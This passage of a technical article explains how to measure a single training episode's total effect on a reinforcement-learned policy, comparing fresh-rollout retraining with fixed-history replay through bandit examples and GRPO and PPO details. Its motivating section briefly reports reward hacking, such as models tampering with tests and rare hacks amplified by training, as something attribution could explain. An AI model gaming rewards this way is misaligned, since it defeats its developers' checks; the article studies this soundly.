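# Measuring an episode's total effect on a reinforcement-learned policy by retraining with fresh rollouts

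## How a policy learns from episodes it produces itself

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts at a task. The model makes an attempt, a scoring rule gives the outcome a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model doesn't need a correct answer to copy. Researchers have long used the method for games and simulated robots, and developers of large language models now rely on it to improve their models' mathematics, programming and general style of reply.

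The *policy* is the trained model, treated as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the actions are the words or word fragments (tokens) that could come next. An *episode*, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task by the current policy, with its actions and rewards. Examples are one worked solution to a mathematics problem and one landing of a simulated spacecraft. The *reward* is the score, which can be very crude for mathematics. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) describes a common setup in which an answer earns 1 if an automatic checker accepts the final result and 0 otherwise.

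Training proceeds in *rounds*. In each round, the current policy produces a batch of episodes, and the algorithm updates the policy on that batch. The updated policy then produces the next batch, and the old batch is usually not used again. This training is *online* because the policy generates the data as training proceeds, so a different policy would have generated different data.

### The update

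The simplest update is the policy gradient, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, derives step by step. Treat a whole answer as a single action. After a round with $N$ answers, the new parameters are

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its behavior, and $\theta'$ for their values after the update. The $i$-th problem is $s_i$, the policy's answer to it is $a_i$, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the policy gave that answer. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the answer more probable. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The *advantage* $A_i$ measures how much better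 the answer did than the policy's average on that problem.

If the policy already solves a problem nine times in ten, its average reward on that problem is 0.9. A correct answer then has an advantage of 0.1 and changes the parameters only slightly, while a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.9 and changes them much more, making that answer less likely. When an episode consists of many separate actions, such as a lander's thruster firings, each action has its own term in the sum and its own advantage.

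Few people train large models with this update unmodified. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists two modifications of it, PPO and GRPO, as widely used choices. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to allow several gradient steps on each batch, which often wrecks the policy under the plain update. Once a good answer has become, say, 20% more probable than it was under the policy that wrote it, PPO stops pushing its probability up. It likewise stops pushing a bad answer's probability down once that has fallen far enough. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, this limit, called clipping, averaged 0.82, against −0.39 for the same objective without it. PPO usually computes advantages with a value model, a second network that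 learns to predict reward and, for a language model, is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In that paper, training with 64 sampled answers per question and one update per round raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

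Dividing by the standard deviation affects how much weight a single episode gets. If 32 of the 64 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1. If only one is right, its advantage is about 7.9, and the 63 wrong ones get about −0.13 each. A lucky first success can therefore get roughly eight times the weight of a routine one.

### Leaving one item out of a fixed dataset

Data attribution is the attempt to trace a model's behavior back to particular items in its training data. Its basic question is a counterfactual: how would the model differ if it had trained without this item? For a fixed dataset the answer is easy to define. Train once on the whole dataset $D$, train again on $D$ without the item $z$, and take the difference

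$$f(\theta(D \setminus \{z\})) - f(\theta(D))$$

where $\theta(D)$ stands for the parameters that come out of training on $D$. The function $f$ is the *target*, a number that someone measures on the final model, such as its error on a test passage or its average reward. *CUPID* (2025), which applies the idea to training data for robots, uses this definition.

An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) gives an idea of how much training such a measurement takes. The researchers picked 50 passages at random from a training set of 1,024, then trained the small language model GPT-2 once on the full set and once without each of the 50. Because randomness in training obscures the effect of a single passage, they repeated this with 50 random seeds and averaged the results, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Within each seed, they kept everything else the same: the starting parameters, the order of the passages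 and the contents of the batches, except that the batch with the missing passage had seven passages instead of eight.

Retraining like this is impractical for most groups when the model is large. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls leave-one-out retraining typically infeasible, and much of the field works on estimating the difference without retraining. Because training involves chance, there are also two questions to answer, which *MAGIC* (2025) separates: how one specific model would have turned out on different data, and how the learning algorithm behaves on average. The first has an exact answer if the dataset and random numbers are fixed. The *LoRIF* experiment addresses the second by averaging over seeds.

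In either version the other 1,023 passages were on disk before training began, and taking one out could not alter them.

### Two routes from an episode to the final policy

In online reinforcement learning, removing an episode can change the data the policy trains on later. If we remove an episode from round 5, we have no existing set of later episodes to hold constant, because the policy trained without it has not yet generated its round 6.

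Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the first account of data attribution for online reinforcement learning in *A Snapshot of Influence*. They described two ways a piece of experience affects the policy. First, it contributes to an update, which changes the parameters. The changed policy then collects different episodes, which feed into later updates and change the parameters again. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call these the optimization effect and the sampling effect, and note that they are generally entangled because each shift in the data alters the parameters that produce the next data.

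Hu and colleagues did not try to follow the second route, because sampling is random and there is no gradient to trace back through it. They warned that scores that ignore this route could contain errors that compound over the rounds. Their method stays within a single round, where the batch already exists and the problem resembles the fixed-dataset one. They acknowledge that the resulting scores therefore have no clear counterfactual meaning.

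Two rounds are enough to show both routes. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) uses a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers, where an episode is one pull. The policy is a single number $p$, the probability of pulling the left lever, and it starts at 0.5. If the left lever always pays 1 and the right lever never pays, $p$ is also the policy's average reward and can serve as the target. After a win, Rege's update rule raises the log-odds of the winning lever by the learning rate divided by the probability of pulling that lever. After a pull that pays nothing, $p$ stays the same. In round 1 the policy pulls left and wins. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update raises $p$ to 0.73, whereas without that episode $p$ would still be 0.5. This direct change to $p$ is the first route. The second route appears in round 2, when the policy trained on the win has a 73% chance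 of pulling left, compared with 50% for the policy trained without it. Since only a left pull brings a reward to learn from, the policy trained on the win is also more likely to learn from round 2.

There are now two ways to rerun round 2 without the first episode. *Fixed-history replay* trains the altered policy on the later episodes already on record. If the recorded second pull was another win on the left, $p$ ends at 0.84 with the first episode and 0.73 without it, a difference of −0.11. If the recorded pull was on the right, $p$ ends at 0.73 with the first episode and 0.50 without it, a difference of −0.23. With fresh sampling, each policy makes its own second pull. Averaged over the possible outcomes, $p$ then ends at about 0.81 with the episode and 0.62 without it, a difference of about −0.2. This difference is the episode's *total effect*, defined as the expected target over fresh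 runs without the episode minus the expected target over fresh runs with it. Replay gives a different number because it trains the altered policy on a pull chosen by the unaltered one. On a fixed dataset, as Rege notes, the two procedures give the same result, because nothing the model learns can change the data it trains on next.

### What the total effect is good for

One use of scoring experience is to decide which of it to train on. In each round, Hu and colleagues scored the individual steps of the episodes and discarded some of those with negative scores. Across their test environments, this matched ordinary training in 20 to 67% fewer rounds. One-round scores, which take little compute, were evidently good enough for that purpose. They are less reliable for predicting effects on the final policy. In a lunar-landing simulator, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful over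 a short stretch of training but helped over a long one. Researchers who want a score for long-run effects need something to check it against, and the total effect is the natural candidate.

The other use is to explain a behavior after it has appeared. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring, such as by tampering with the tests a program is supposed to pass. According to *SimHack* (2026), reinforcement learning can discover hacks that are rare at first and then amplify them rapidly. A rare hack must occur in an episode before training can reward it, and GRPO gives an episode an especially large advantage when it is the only success in its group. The final policy might therefore not hack at all if that one early episode had never entered an update.

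Some evidence suggests that the answer will often be yes. *SimHack* is a method for predicting the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. It makes this prediction before the run starts, using a few reference runs and the planned training recipe, and its median relative error in coding experiments was 11.3%. If onset is that predictable from the recipe, a single lucky episode probably did not shift onset very far in most of those runs. This evidence is indirect, however, and covers only hacks that were common enough to study.

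OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. The company traced the habit to the training of a "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal had accidentally favored creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. The faulty reward explains why goblin metaphors scored well, but reruns are needed to find out whether every run with that reward would have settled on goblins, or whether this one did because a few early answers happened to contain one and scored well.

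Such reruns would estimate a change in probability. Suppose 90 of 100 fresh runs that keep a suspect episode end with a policy that hacks, compared with 40 of 100 that leave it out. If the target is 1 for a policy that hacks and 0 for one that does not, the estimated total effect is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. The episode makes hacking much more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for hacking.

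## What is removed and what is run again

Measuring a total effect takes two sets of training runs that start from the same point and differ in a single update. Call the round that produced the episode $t$ and the last round $T$. The procedure has six steps:

1. Restore the learner to its exact state just before the update of round $t$, and load the batch of episodes that the recorded run collected in that round.
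2. Apply the update without the episode in question.
3. Let the resulting policy collect its own batch in round $t+1$, update it on that batch, and continue in the same way to round $T$.
4. Measure the target on the final policy.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with new random numbers and average the results. These are the removal runs.
6. Do the same with the episode kept in the update. These are the baseline runs. Subtract their average from the average of the removal runs.

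The baseline runs have to be fresh too, because the recorded run is only one of many ways training could have continued from that point.

The state in step 1 includes more than the policy's parameters. Adam, an optimizer widely used for language models, sets each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients, so a learner that restarts with empty averages takes different steps on the same data. PPO's value network must also be restored to the same point, because it helps determine the advantages in later rounds. Some algorithms also keep old episodes for reuse. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that does this and prioritizes episodes with large advantages. A rerun of that algorithm must also restore the saved episodes.

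Few projects save all of this in every round. If the nearest checkpoint comes from an earlier round, we can start from it and train the learner on the recorded batches up to round $t$. Fixed-history replay is harmless here because the learner is unaltered up to that point and the recorded batches are the ones it produced.

The other episodes of round $t$ stay the same, because the policy produced the whole batch before the update. The first new data appear in round $t+1$. An episode from the last round has no later data, so its total effect is just the effect of changing that one update.

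### The definition in symbols

Rege defines the quantity by attaching a weight to the data of each round. Weight 1 means ordinary training. Weight 0 means that the learner observes the data but doesn't update on them. To alter round $t$ alone, set the weights to

$$w_s = 1 + \epsilon\,\mathbf{1}\{s=t\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{s=t\}$ is 1 in round $t$ and 0 in every other round. With $\epsilon = 0$ nothing changes. With $\epsilon = -1$ the weight of round $t$ drops to 0, which is Rege's version of removal. Values in between shrink the update part of the way, and the first-order influence is the rate of change at $\epsilon = 0$. Rege's model has one interaction per round. When a round has a whole batch, the altered weight applies to one episode and the others keep weight 1.

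Let $z_{1:t}$ be the prefix and $z_{t+1:T}$ a possible continuation. The learner moves from round to round by $\theta_{s+1} = U_s(\theta_s, z_s, w_s)$, where $U_s$ is the update and $\theta_s$ now stands for the learner's whole state, including the optimizer and value network. The expected target is

$$\Psi_t^{\epsilon}(z_{1:t}) = \sum_{z_{t+1:T}} Q_t^{\epsilon}(z_{t+1:T} \mid z_{1:t})\; F\!\left(\theta_{T+1}^{\epsilon}(z_{1:T})\right)$$

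Here $Q_t^{\epsilon}$ is the probability that the altered learner collects this particular continuation, $\theta_{T+1}^{\epsilon}$ is the state it ends in after training on it, and $F$ is the target. The total effect is

$$\Psi_t^{-1}(z_{1:t}) - \Psi_t^{0}(z_{1:t})$$

If a language model's answers have a length limit, the sum is finite but has far too many terms to compute. Each run of the procedure draws one continuation with the right probability, so the average over runs estimates the sum.

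Both terms of the difference use the same fixed prefix. Rege points out that this is legitimate because the weight only takes effect once the episode exists. Changing the weight can't affect how likely the episode, or anything before it, was to happen.

The measured effect depends heavily on how much of the history we hold fixed. In the two-lever bandit, if we hold fixed only the first pull, the win on the left lever, we get the total effect of about −0.2.

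If we hold the whole recorded history fixed, including the second pull, the expectation is over a single path. The formula then gives the same result as fixed-history replay, −0.11 or −0.23 depending on the recorded second pull. That pull happened after the episode, and the altered policy might not have made the same one.

Holding less fixed causes a different problem, which is that the result no longer measures the effect of the particular win that occurred. Suppose we start the runs before the first pull. In half of them the policy pulls left and wins, and suppressing the update lowers the final probability of pulling left by about 0.2. In the other half it pulls right and earns nothing, so there is no update to suppress and the effect is zero. The average, about −0.1, is the effect of learning from round 1 regardless of what happened in it. Rege also defines an average of this kind and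 calls it a "slot-level" influence.

The effect is therefore defined for an episode at the time it occurred, and the same text can have different effects at different times. For example, a correct solution may be the only success in its group in round 3, while in round 300 the same solution may be in a group where all eight attempts succeed, so its advantage under GRPO is zero.

### Three ways to remove an episode

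Under *suppression*, we set the episode's weight to 0. The algorithm computes every advantage with the episode in the batch, then leaves the episode's own term out of the update. Under *deletion*, we remove the episode from the batch before the algorithm computes any advantages. Under *replacement*, we run the policy of round $t$ on the same task again and substitute the new episode for the old one.

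If each advantage depends only on its own episode, suppression and deletion differ at most in the size of the batch. GRPO is different because it compares each answer with the rest of its group. If one answer in a group of eight is right and earns 1, and the other seven are wrong and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer then has an advantage of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, and each wrong one has $-1/\sqrt{7} \approx -0.38$. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) states that no advantage in a group of $G$ answers can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, so the right answer here has the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. With right-or-wrong rewards, the size of an advantage depends only on how many answers in the group are right. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) notes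 that the content of the answer and the policy's confidence on the question have no effect.

If we suppress the success, the seven failures keep their advantages of −0.38 each, which add up to −2.65, so the update still makes those seven answers less likely. If we delete the success before computing the advantages, the remaining seven rewards are all 0 and their standard deviation is 0. GRPO then sets the advantages to zero, as *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) describes, and the group contributes nothing to the update.

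A toy policy illustrates the size of the difference. It can give only two answers, one right and one wrong, and gives the right one with probability 1/8. Its single parameter is the log-odds of the right answer. Training on all eight episodes, one success and seven failures, raises the log-odds by 0.33 times the learning rate. With the success suppressed, the failures alone raise it by 0.04 times the learning rate, and with the success deleted, the increase is 0. Under replacement, the new attempt succeeds one time in eight, which restores the full 0.33, and otherwise the increase is 0. The average is again 0.04, but it comes from a large increase in a few runs instead of a small one in every run. A real language model can give many wrong answers, so much of the probability that seven failures lose may go to other wrong answers.

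These numbers fit a more general result. *Behavior Injection* (2025) derives that the influence of one question on a single GRPO step is proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of right answers in the group. The square root is 0.33 when one answer in eight is right and 0 when none of seven is.

Deletion also changes the other episodes' advantages when the rewards left in the group still differ. In a group of eight episodes with two successes, each success has an advantage of 1.73. Suppressing one success leaves the other's advantage at 1.73, while deleting it leaves one success in seven and raises the other's advantage to 2.45. This increase partly makes up for the missing success, so the measured effect of either success is likely to be smaller under deletion.

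Suppression suits questions about what the learner gained from the episode's own gradient. Deletion suits questions about what the episode contributed to the batch, including its effect on how the algorithm scored the other episodes. Replacement is best for questions about luck, such as whether a model learned to cheat because of one fortunate early attempt. It compares that attempt with what the same policy would otherwise have written, which might have been another cheat. If the policy already cheated on half its attempts, replacing one cheating attempt would usually matter little, even if suppressing it removed a sizable gradient.

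Replacement also changes what the runs hold fixed, because each removal run samples a new episode in place of the original and keeps the rest of the group as recorded. Redrawing the whole group would be an even weaker condition. At a success rate of 1/8, one new answer is right 12.5% of the time, but eight new answers include at least one right answer 66% of the time.

Most gradient-based scores correspond to suppression. For example, Hu and colleagues score records that include an advantage PPO has already computed. They expected their framework to extend to GRPO as long as each sample has a well-defined gradient. Each answer in the group of eight has one once the advantages are fixed, but that gradient leaves out the answer's effect on the other seven answers' advantages.

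### Settings inside the update

Even with suppression, the result depends on several details of the update, including the divisor. Training code usually averages gradients over a batch or a smaller minibatch. After removing one of $b$ episodes, we can keep dividing by $b$, which leaves the weight of the others unchanged, or divide by $b-1$, which raises it. The increase is 0.4% in a batch of 256 but 14% in a minibatch of eight. Liu and colleagues keep the original divisor in RL-LOO, their leave-one-out measure for reinforcement learning. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, drop whole episodes after computing the advantages, then rescale the weights of the remaining ones to average 1. The rescaling is sensible for improving training, which is their aim, but in a measurement of one episode's effect it would mix in the effect of giving every other episode more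 weight.

Gradient clipping raises a similar issue. Hu and colleagues capped the length of the gradient at 0.5 in their control tasks. When a batch's gradient exceeds such a cap, the software shrinks the whole gradient, so one episode with a very large gradient can reduce the contribution of all the others. Removing that episode then makes the other contributions larger. Adam also causes this problem because its step is not a simple sum of contributions from separate episodes. In both cases, subtracting the episode's gradient from the recorded step gives the wrong answer, so it is safer to rerun the optimizer step on the reduced batch.

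PPO also goes over each batch several times. In the control tasks of Hu and colleagues, a round collected 2,048 time steps and used them for 10 passes in minibatches of 64, so each time step entered 10 of the round's 320 gradient steps. Removing an episode from the round means removing it from all 10 passes. RL-LOO removes only one use of one sample in one minibatch. The sample's uses in the other passes remain and can make up for much of what was removed. If PPO's clipping would have stopped the sample from changing its action's probability after six passes anyway, removing it from one pass may change almost nothing. In algorithms that reuse old episodes in later rounds, the episode must also be deleted from the replay buffer.

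A time step is only part of an episode, so to remove the episode we have to remove all its time steps. In the lunar-landing simulator, for example, a safe landing earns 100 points at the end. PPO adds this reward to the advantages of earlier actions, with a discount for each step. At the settings of Hu and colleagues, the discount factor is about 0.94 per step, so the landing adds about 54 points to the advantage of the action ten steps earlier. If we remove only the last time step, the update loses one action, but the earlier actions keep their credit for the landing. This problem mostly disappears for language models, because Hu and colleagues treat a prompt and its complete answer as one unit.

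The value network also trains on the episode, by learning to predict its reward. If we suppress only the policy's part of the loss, the episode still influences later advantages through the value network. Rege's weight of 0 means that the learner as a whole does not update on the episode, so we remove both the policy's and the value network's parts of the loss.

### Placing published methods

Researchers use "influence" for many different quantities, which Rege sorts by three choices: what a method removes, what happens to later data, and what the method measures. None of these choices determines the others. To find the total effect, a method removes one episode at the time it occurred, samples fresh data until the end of training, and takes its measurement on the final policy.

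Some methods remove a larger unit than an episode. *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RFT-Inf, which scores a training example by how its removal affects the final training reward. If the example is a mathematics question that comes up repeatedly, removing it also removes every group of answers the policy would have written for it. A question could therefore have a large effect even if no single answer to it mattered much.

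Methods differ most in how they treat later data. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by four of the researchers behind RL-LOO, follows an effect across several rounds but keeps the recorded batches, so it is fixed-history replay. Hu and colleagues measure effects only within one round. To check their scores, they removed all the time steps with negative scores from one round's batch, retrained from that round's starting policy and immediately compared average rewards. This mostly raised the reward, whereas removing a similar number of time steps at random mostly lowered it. The result supports using the scores to guide a single update, but the altered policy never collected any training data. DIEM, the method in *Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers an even shorter span,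 defining a sample's importance by the change in the batch's reward after one gradient step.

The target can be a particular behavior instead of reward. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behavior with a known cause in GRPO training and tested whether gradient scores could identify the episodes that caused it. Rege also separates out work on off-policy evaluation, which uses old data to estimate how well a policy would perform, so removing an item changes the estimate but not the policy.

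| Work | What it removes or scores | Later data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rege | One episode, at the time it occurred | Sampled anew to the end | Final policy |
| Liu and colleagues, RL-LOO | One use of a sample in one minibatch | Sampled anew | Stand-in for the final policy's reward |
| *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* | One training record | Recorded batches | Target built from a better policy's later episodes |
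| Tan and colleagues, RFT-Inf | One training example | Approximated from the course of training | Final training reward |
| Hu and colleagues | One time step, or one prompt with its answer | None: stops after the round | Probability of an action, or stand-in for reward |
| Shu and colleagues | One episode | None: scored before the update | Fit to answers people prefer |
| Tan and colleagues, DIEM | One sample in one batch | None: stops after one gradient step | Reward on the same batch |
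| Nautiyal | One episode | None: gradient scores only | Planted behavior |

RL-LOO comes closest to the total effect among the measures that researchers have tested by retraining. In a two-round experiment on FrozenLake, a small grid game, Liu and colleagues removed single records and let the altered policy collect its own later data, using 256 retraining runs. Rege worked out the total effect exactly, but only for two-round bandits.

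The sign conventions also differ. If an episode helped the policy earn more reward, its total effect on average reward is negative, because removing the episode lowers the reward. DIEM subtracts in the opposite order, so a helpful sample scores positive. RL-LOO subtracts in the same order as the total effect, but Liu and colleagues apply it to the negative of their reward measure, so a helpful sample also scores positive.

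## How changed later data enters the total effect

Rege works out exactly how much the changed parameters and the changed later data each contribute to the first-order influence, which is the rate of change in the expected target at $\epsilon = 0$.

### Splitting the influence with the product rule

With the prefix fixed, the formula for the expected target can be written more briefly. Let $c$ be a possible continuation, $Q^{\epsilon}(c)$ its probability, and $G^{\epsilon}(c)$ the target after training on it:

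$$\Psi^{\epsilon} = \sum_c Q^{\epsilon}(c)\,G^{\epsilon}(c)$$

Both factors depend on the weight, so the product rule gives two sums:

$$\left.\frac{d\Psi^{\epsilon}}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = \sum_c Q^{0}(c)\,\dot G(c) \;+\; \sum_c \dot Q(c)\,G^{0}(c)$$

The dots stand for rates of change at $\epsilon = 0$. The left sum is the fixed-history response averaged over baseline continuations. Each continuation keeps its baseline probability, and only the learner's response to it changes. The right sum is the future-data term, in which each continuation leads to the same final policy as before and only its probability changes.

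Removal means $\epsilon = -1$, so a linear estimate of the total effect is minus the influence.

Replaying many baseline runs, instead of only the recorded one, and averaging the results would estimate the whole left-hand sum but still leave out the future-data term.

The formula requires both factors to change smoothly with the weight. PPO's clipping breaks this condition because an action's contribution to the gradient drops abruptly to zero at the clipping limit. For their first-order method, Liu and colleagues therefore used a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the policy that collected the data.

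The same two-part derivative appears in work on predictive models that affect the people they make predictions about. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, give the example of a bank that predicts defaults from the number of credit lines a customer has open, which leads customers to open more of them. They also give a small example of what happens if we drop the second part. A model has a single parameter $\theta$, its loss on a data point $z$ is $\theta z$, and the average of $z$ is $a_1\theta + a_0$, so the data shift with the model. With $a_1 = 1$ and $a_0 = 0.5$, the expected loss is $\theta^2 + 0.5\,\theta$, which is lowest at $\theta = -0.25$. Gradient descent that treats each batch as fixed data stops only where the average of $z$ is zero, at $\theta = -0.5$. The expected loss there is 0, the same as at $\theta = 0$, so a learner that started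 from 0 would not have reduced its expected loss.

### Which continuations become likelier, and how they end

The probabilities of all continuations add up to 1 at every weight, so their rates of change add up to 0. One continuation can become likelier only if others become less likely. We can therefore subtract any constant from the target without changing the future-data term. Rege subtracts the target of the policy just after the update of round $t$, which we can call $b$:

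$$\sum_c \dot Q(c)\,G^{0}(c) = \sum_c \dot Q(c)\,\bigl[G^{0}(c) - b\bigr]$$

In this centered form, a continuation contributes according to how far later training along it moves the target.

We can also write the term as a covariance. Let $S(c) = \dot Q(c)/Q^{0}(c)$ be the relative rate at which a continuation becomes likelier. Its average over baseline runs is 0, so

$$\sum_c \dot Q(c)\,G^{0}(c) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[S(c)\,G^{0}(c)\bigr] = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(S(c),\,G^{0}(c)\bigr)$$

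This holds as long as a small change in weight does not make previously impossible continuations possible. The future-data term is positive if giving the episode more weight makes continuations that end with a high target more likely, and negative if it makes those that end with a low target more likely.

The term vanishes in three situations. In one, the later data do not depend on the learner. Rege proves that the total effect then equals the average fixed-history effect, both for full removal and for small changes in weight. This covers a fixed dataset and a stream of data that depends on its own past but not on the learner, such as games between two older policies that no longer train.

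The term also vanishes if every continuation ends with the same target. Suppose both levers of the two-lever bandit give no reward after round 1. A policy with a different probability of pulling left will make different pulls in round 2, but it learns nothing from them. Replay then gives the right answer even though the later data differ.

The covariance can be zero even when both the data and the endings vary. For example, removing an episode might make a language model less likely to open its answers with a certain phrase. If runs with and without the phrase end with the same average score, this change in the data adds nothing to the effect on the score. The later episodes of baseline and removal runs can therefore differ greatly even when the future-data term is small.

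### A bandit in which replay gets the sign wrong

In the two-lever bandit from the beginning, fixed-history replay gave effects of the wrong size but the right sign. Rege proves that the sign can also be wrong, since in some two-round bandits the expected fixed-history response is negative while the first-order influence is positive.

The following settings are within the range the proof covers. The policy pulls the left lever with probability $p$, which starts at 1/4. The left lever always gives a reward of 1, and the right lever gives 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. The learning rate is $(\ln 3)/4 \approx 0.275$ in round 1 and 2 in round 2. The target is the final value of $p$.

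In round 1 the policy pulls left and wins. Under the same update rule as before, in which only wins change the policy, the log-odds of the left lever rise by $0.275/0.25$, or $\ln 3$. This takes them from $-\ln 3$ to 0, and $p$ from 1/4 to 1/2. If we remove the episode, $p$ stays at 1/4.

From $p = 1/2$, a win on the left in round 2 raises the log-odds by $2/0.5 = 4$, and a win on the right lowers them by 4. From $p = 1/4$, a win on the left raises them by $2/0.25 = 8$, and a win on the right lowers them by $2/0.75 \approx 2.67$.

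| Round 2 | Probability with episode | Probability without | Final $p$ with episode | Final $p$ without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, pays | 0.5000 | 0.2500 | 0.9820 | 0.9990 |
| Right, pays | 0.4750 | 0.7125 | 0.0180 | 0.0226 |
| Right, pays nothing | 0.0250 | 0.0375 | 0.5000 | 0.2500 |

With the episode, the expected final $p$ is 0.512. If we remove the episode and sample fresh data, we combine the two "without" columns and get 0.275, so the total effect is −0.237. If we remove it but keep the later histories fixed, we weight the final values without the episode by the probabilities from the runs that kept it. This gives 0.5165 instead of 0.5121, an increase of about 0.004. The win on the left nearly doubled the expected final probability of pulling left, but replaying the fixed histories would suggest that it very slightly reduced that probability.

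Replay gives an increase because the update divides by the learner's probability of the pull. The learner that missed the first win starts round 2 behind, with a 1/4 probability of pulling left. When it trains on a recorded win on the left, dividing by this lower probability makes its step twice as large as the other learner's, and it ends slightly higher. After a recorded win on the right, it takes a smaller step down than the other learner and again ends slightly higher.

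With fresh sampling, this learner pulls left in a quarter of runs instead of half, so it seldom gets the win on the left that would let it catch up. Because the learning rate is large and both levers nearly always give a reward, the final policy strongly prefers whichever lever the learner pulled in round 2. The expected final $p$ is therefore close to the probability of pulling left in that round.

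Rege's main text explains the reversal differently, attributing it to a zero reward on the worse lever, which it says drives the learner toward the better one. But under the paper's own update rule, a zero reward leaves the policy unchanged, and the proof starts from a win on the better lever. Zero rewards work against the reversal. In the only continuation with a zero reward, $p$ falls from 0.50 to 0.25 under replay, and the average is positive only because this continuation is rare.

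The two terms of the first-order influence also have opposite signs. Raising the weight of the first win raises $p$ at the start of round 2 at a rate of 0.275. A left pull leads to a final $p$ of 0.982, and a right pull to 0.042 on average. The future-data term is the rate times the difference between these final values, $0.275 \times 0.940 \approx 0.258$. Adding the expected fixed-history response of −0.012 gives an influence of 0.246. Reversing the sign gives a linear estimate of −0.246 for the total effect, close to the exact value of −0.237.

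The conditions for a reversal are fairly narrow. Rege's proof holds for any round-2 learning rate above 1, if the right lever pays almost as often as the left. At a learning rate of 2, the first-order quantities have opposite signs when the right lever pays in more than about 87% of pulls, and the effects of full removal have opposite signs above about 91.5%. A learning rate of 2 is also extreme, since a single win moves the policy from 50% to 98%. Rege shows that the gap shrinks quickly as learning rates fall.

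The reversal also depends on how we carry out the replay. Rege's version divides by the altered learner's probability of the recorded pull, although the unaltered learner made that pull. If we divide by the recorded probability of 1/2 instead, the average fixed-history effect becomes −0.029, which has the right sign but is only about an eighth of the total effect. Anyone who replays PPO faces the same choice, because its update also divides by a probability that normally comes from the policy that collected the data.

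Approximation doesn't explain any of these differences, since every figure is exact up to rounding. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that data attribution methods in general can disagree either because one approximates badly or because they estimate different counterfactual effects. In a small image classifier with fixed training data, they found that exact influence rankings changed when they changed the training that followed the intervention. They recommend comparing an estimator with a reference that measures the same effect. A score for total effects therefore needs to be tested against fresh sampling, even if it agrees well with replay.

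The fixed-history question is the right one for some purposes. *D'BEAST* (2026), a method for explaining the decisions of autonomous driving agents, replays a fixed log exactly and can remove either a whole update or only the penalty for a bad event. This suits someone who wants to trace a decision to penalized experiences in the log. The replay does not show how the agent would have driven, or what it would have learned from that driving, if the experience had never entered training.

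### Splitting a full removal

For a small change in the episode's weight, the two sums add up exactly to the influence. When we remove the episode entirely, how much of the effect we assign to changed data depends on the order in which we make the changes.

Causal inference has a long-standing version of this problem. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. To find the natural direct effect of the drug, we give it to patients but hold their aspirin intake at what it would have been without the drug. To find the indirect effect, we withhold the drug and give patients the aspirin they would have taken with it. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect of starting the drug minus the indirect effect of stopping it. The direct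 and indirect effects of starting the drug add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general.

In our case, removal corresponds to the drug and the later data to the aspirin. The natural direct effect is the average fixed-history effect, which is +0.004 in the bandit. If we then let the altered learner collect its own data, the expected target falls by 0.241. We can also change the data first, by keeping the episode in the update but drawing the round-2 pull with the altered learner's probabilities. This lowers the expected target by 0.235, and removing the episode from the update then lowers it by another 0.002. Both orders give a total of −0.237, but the part that does not come from changed data is +0.004 in the first order and −0.002 in the second.

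Pearl notes that natural effects are hard to estimate in people because we would need to see the same patient both with and without the drug. In reinforcement learning, we can restore the learner, record the episodes that the altered version collects, and train the unaltered version on them. For comparisons with replay, it is more useful to change the update first and the later data second. The future-data part then equals the total effect minus the average fixed-history effect. This difference is the error in estimating the total effect by averaging replays over many baseline runs.

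### What replay data cannot determine

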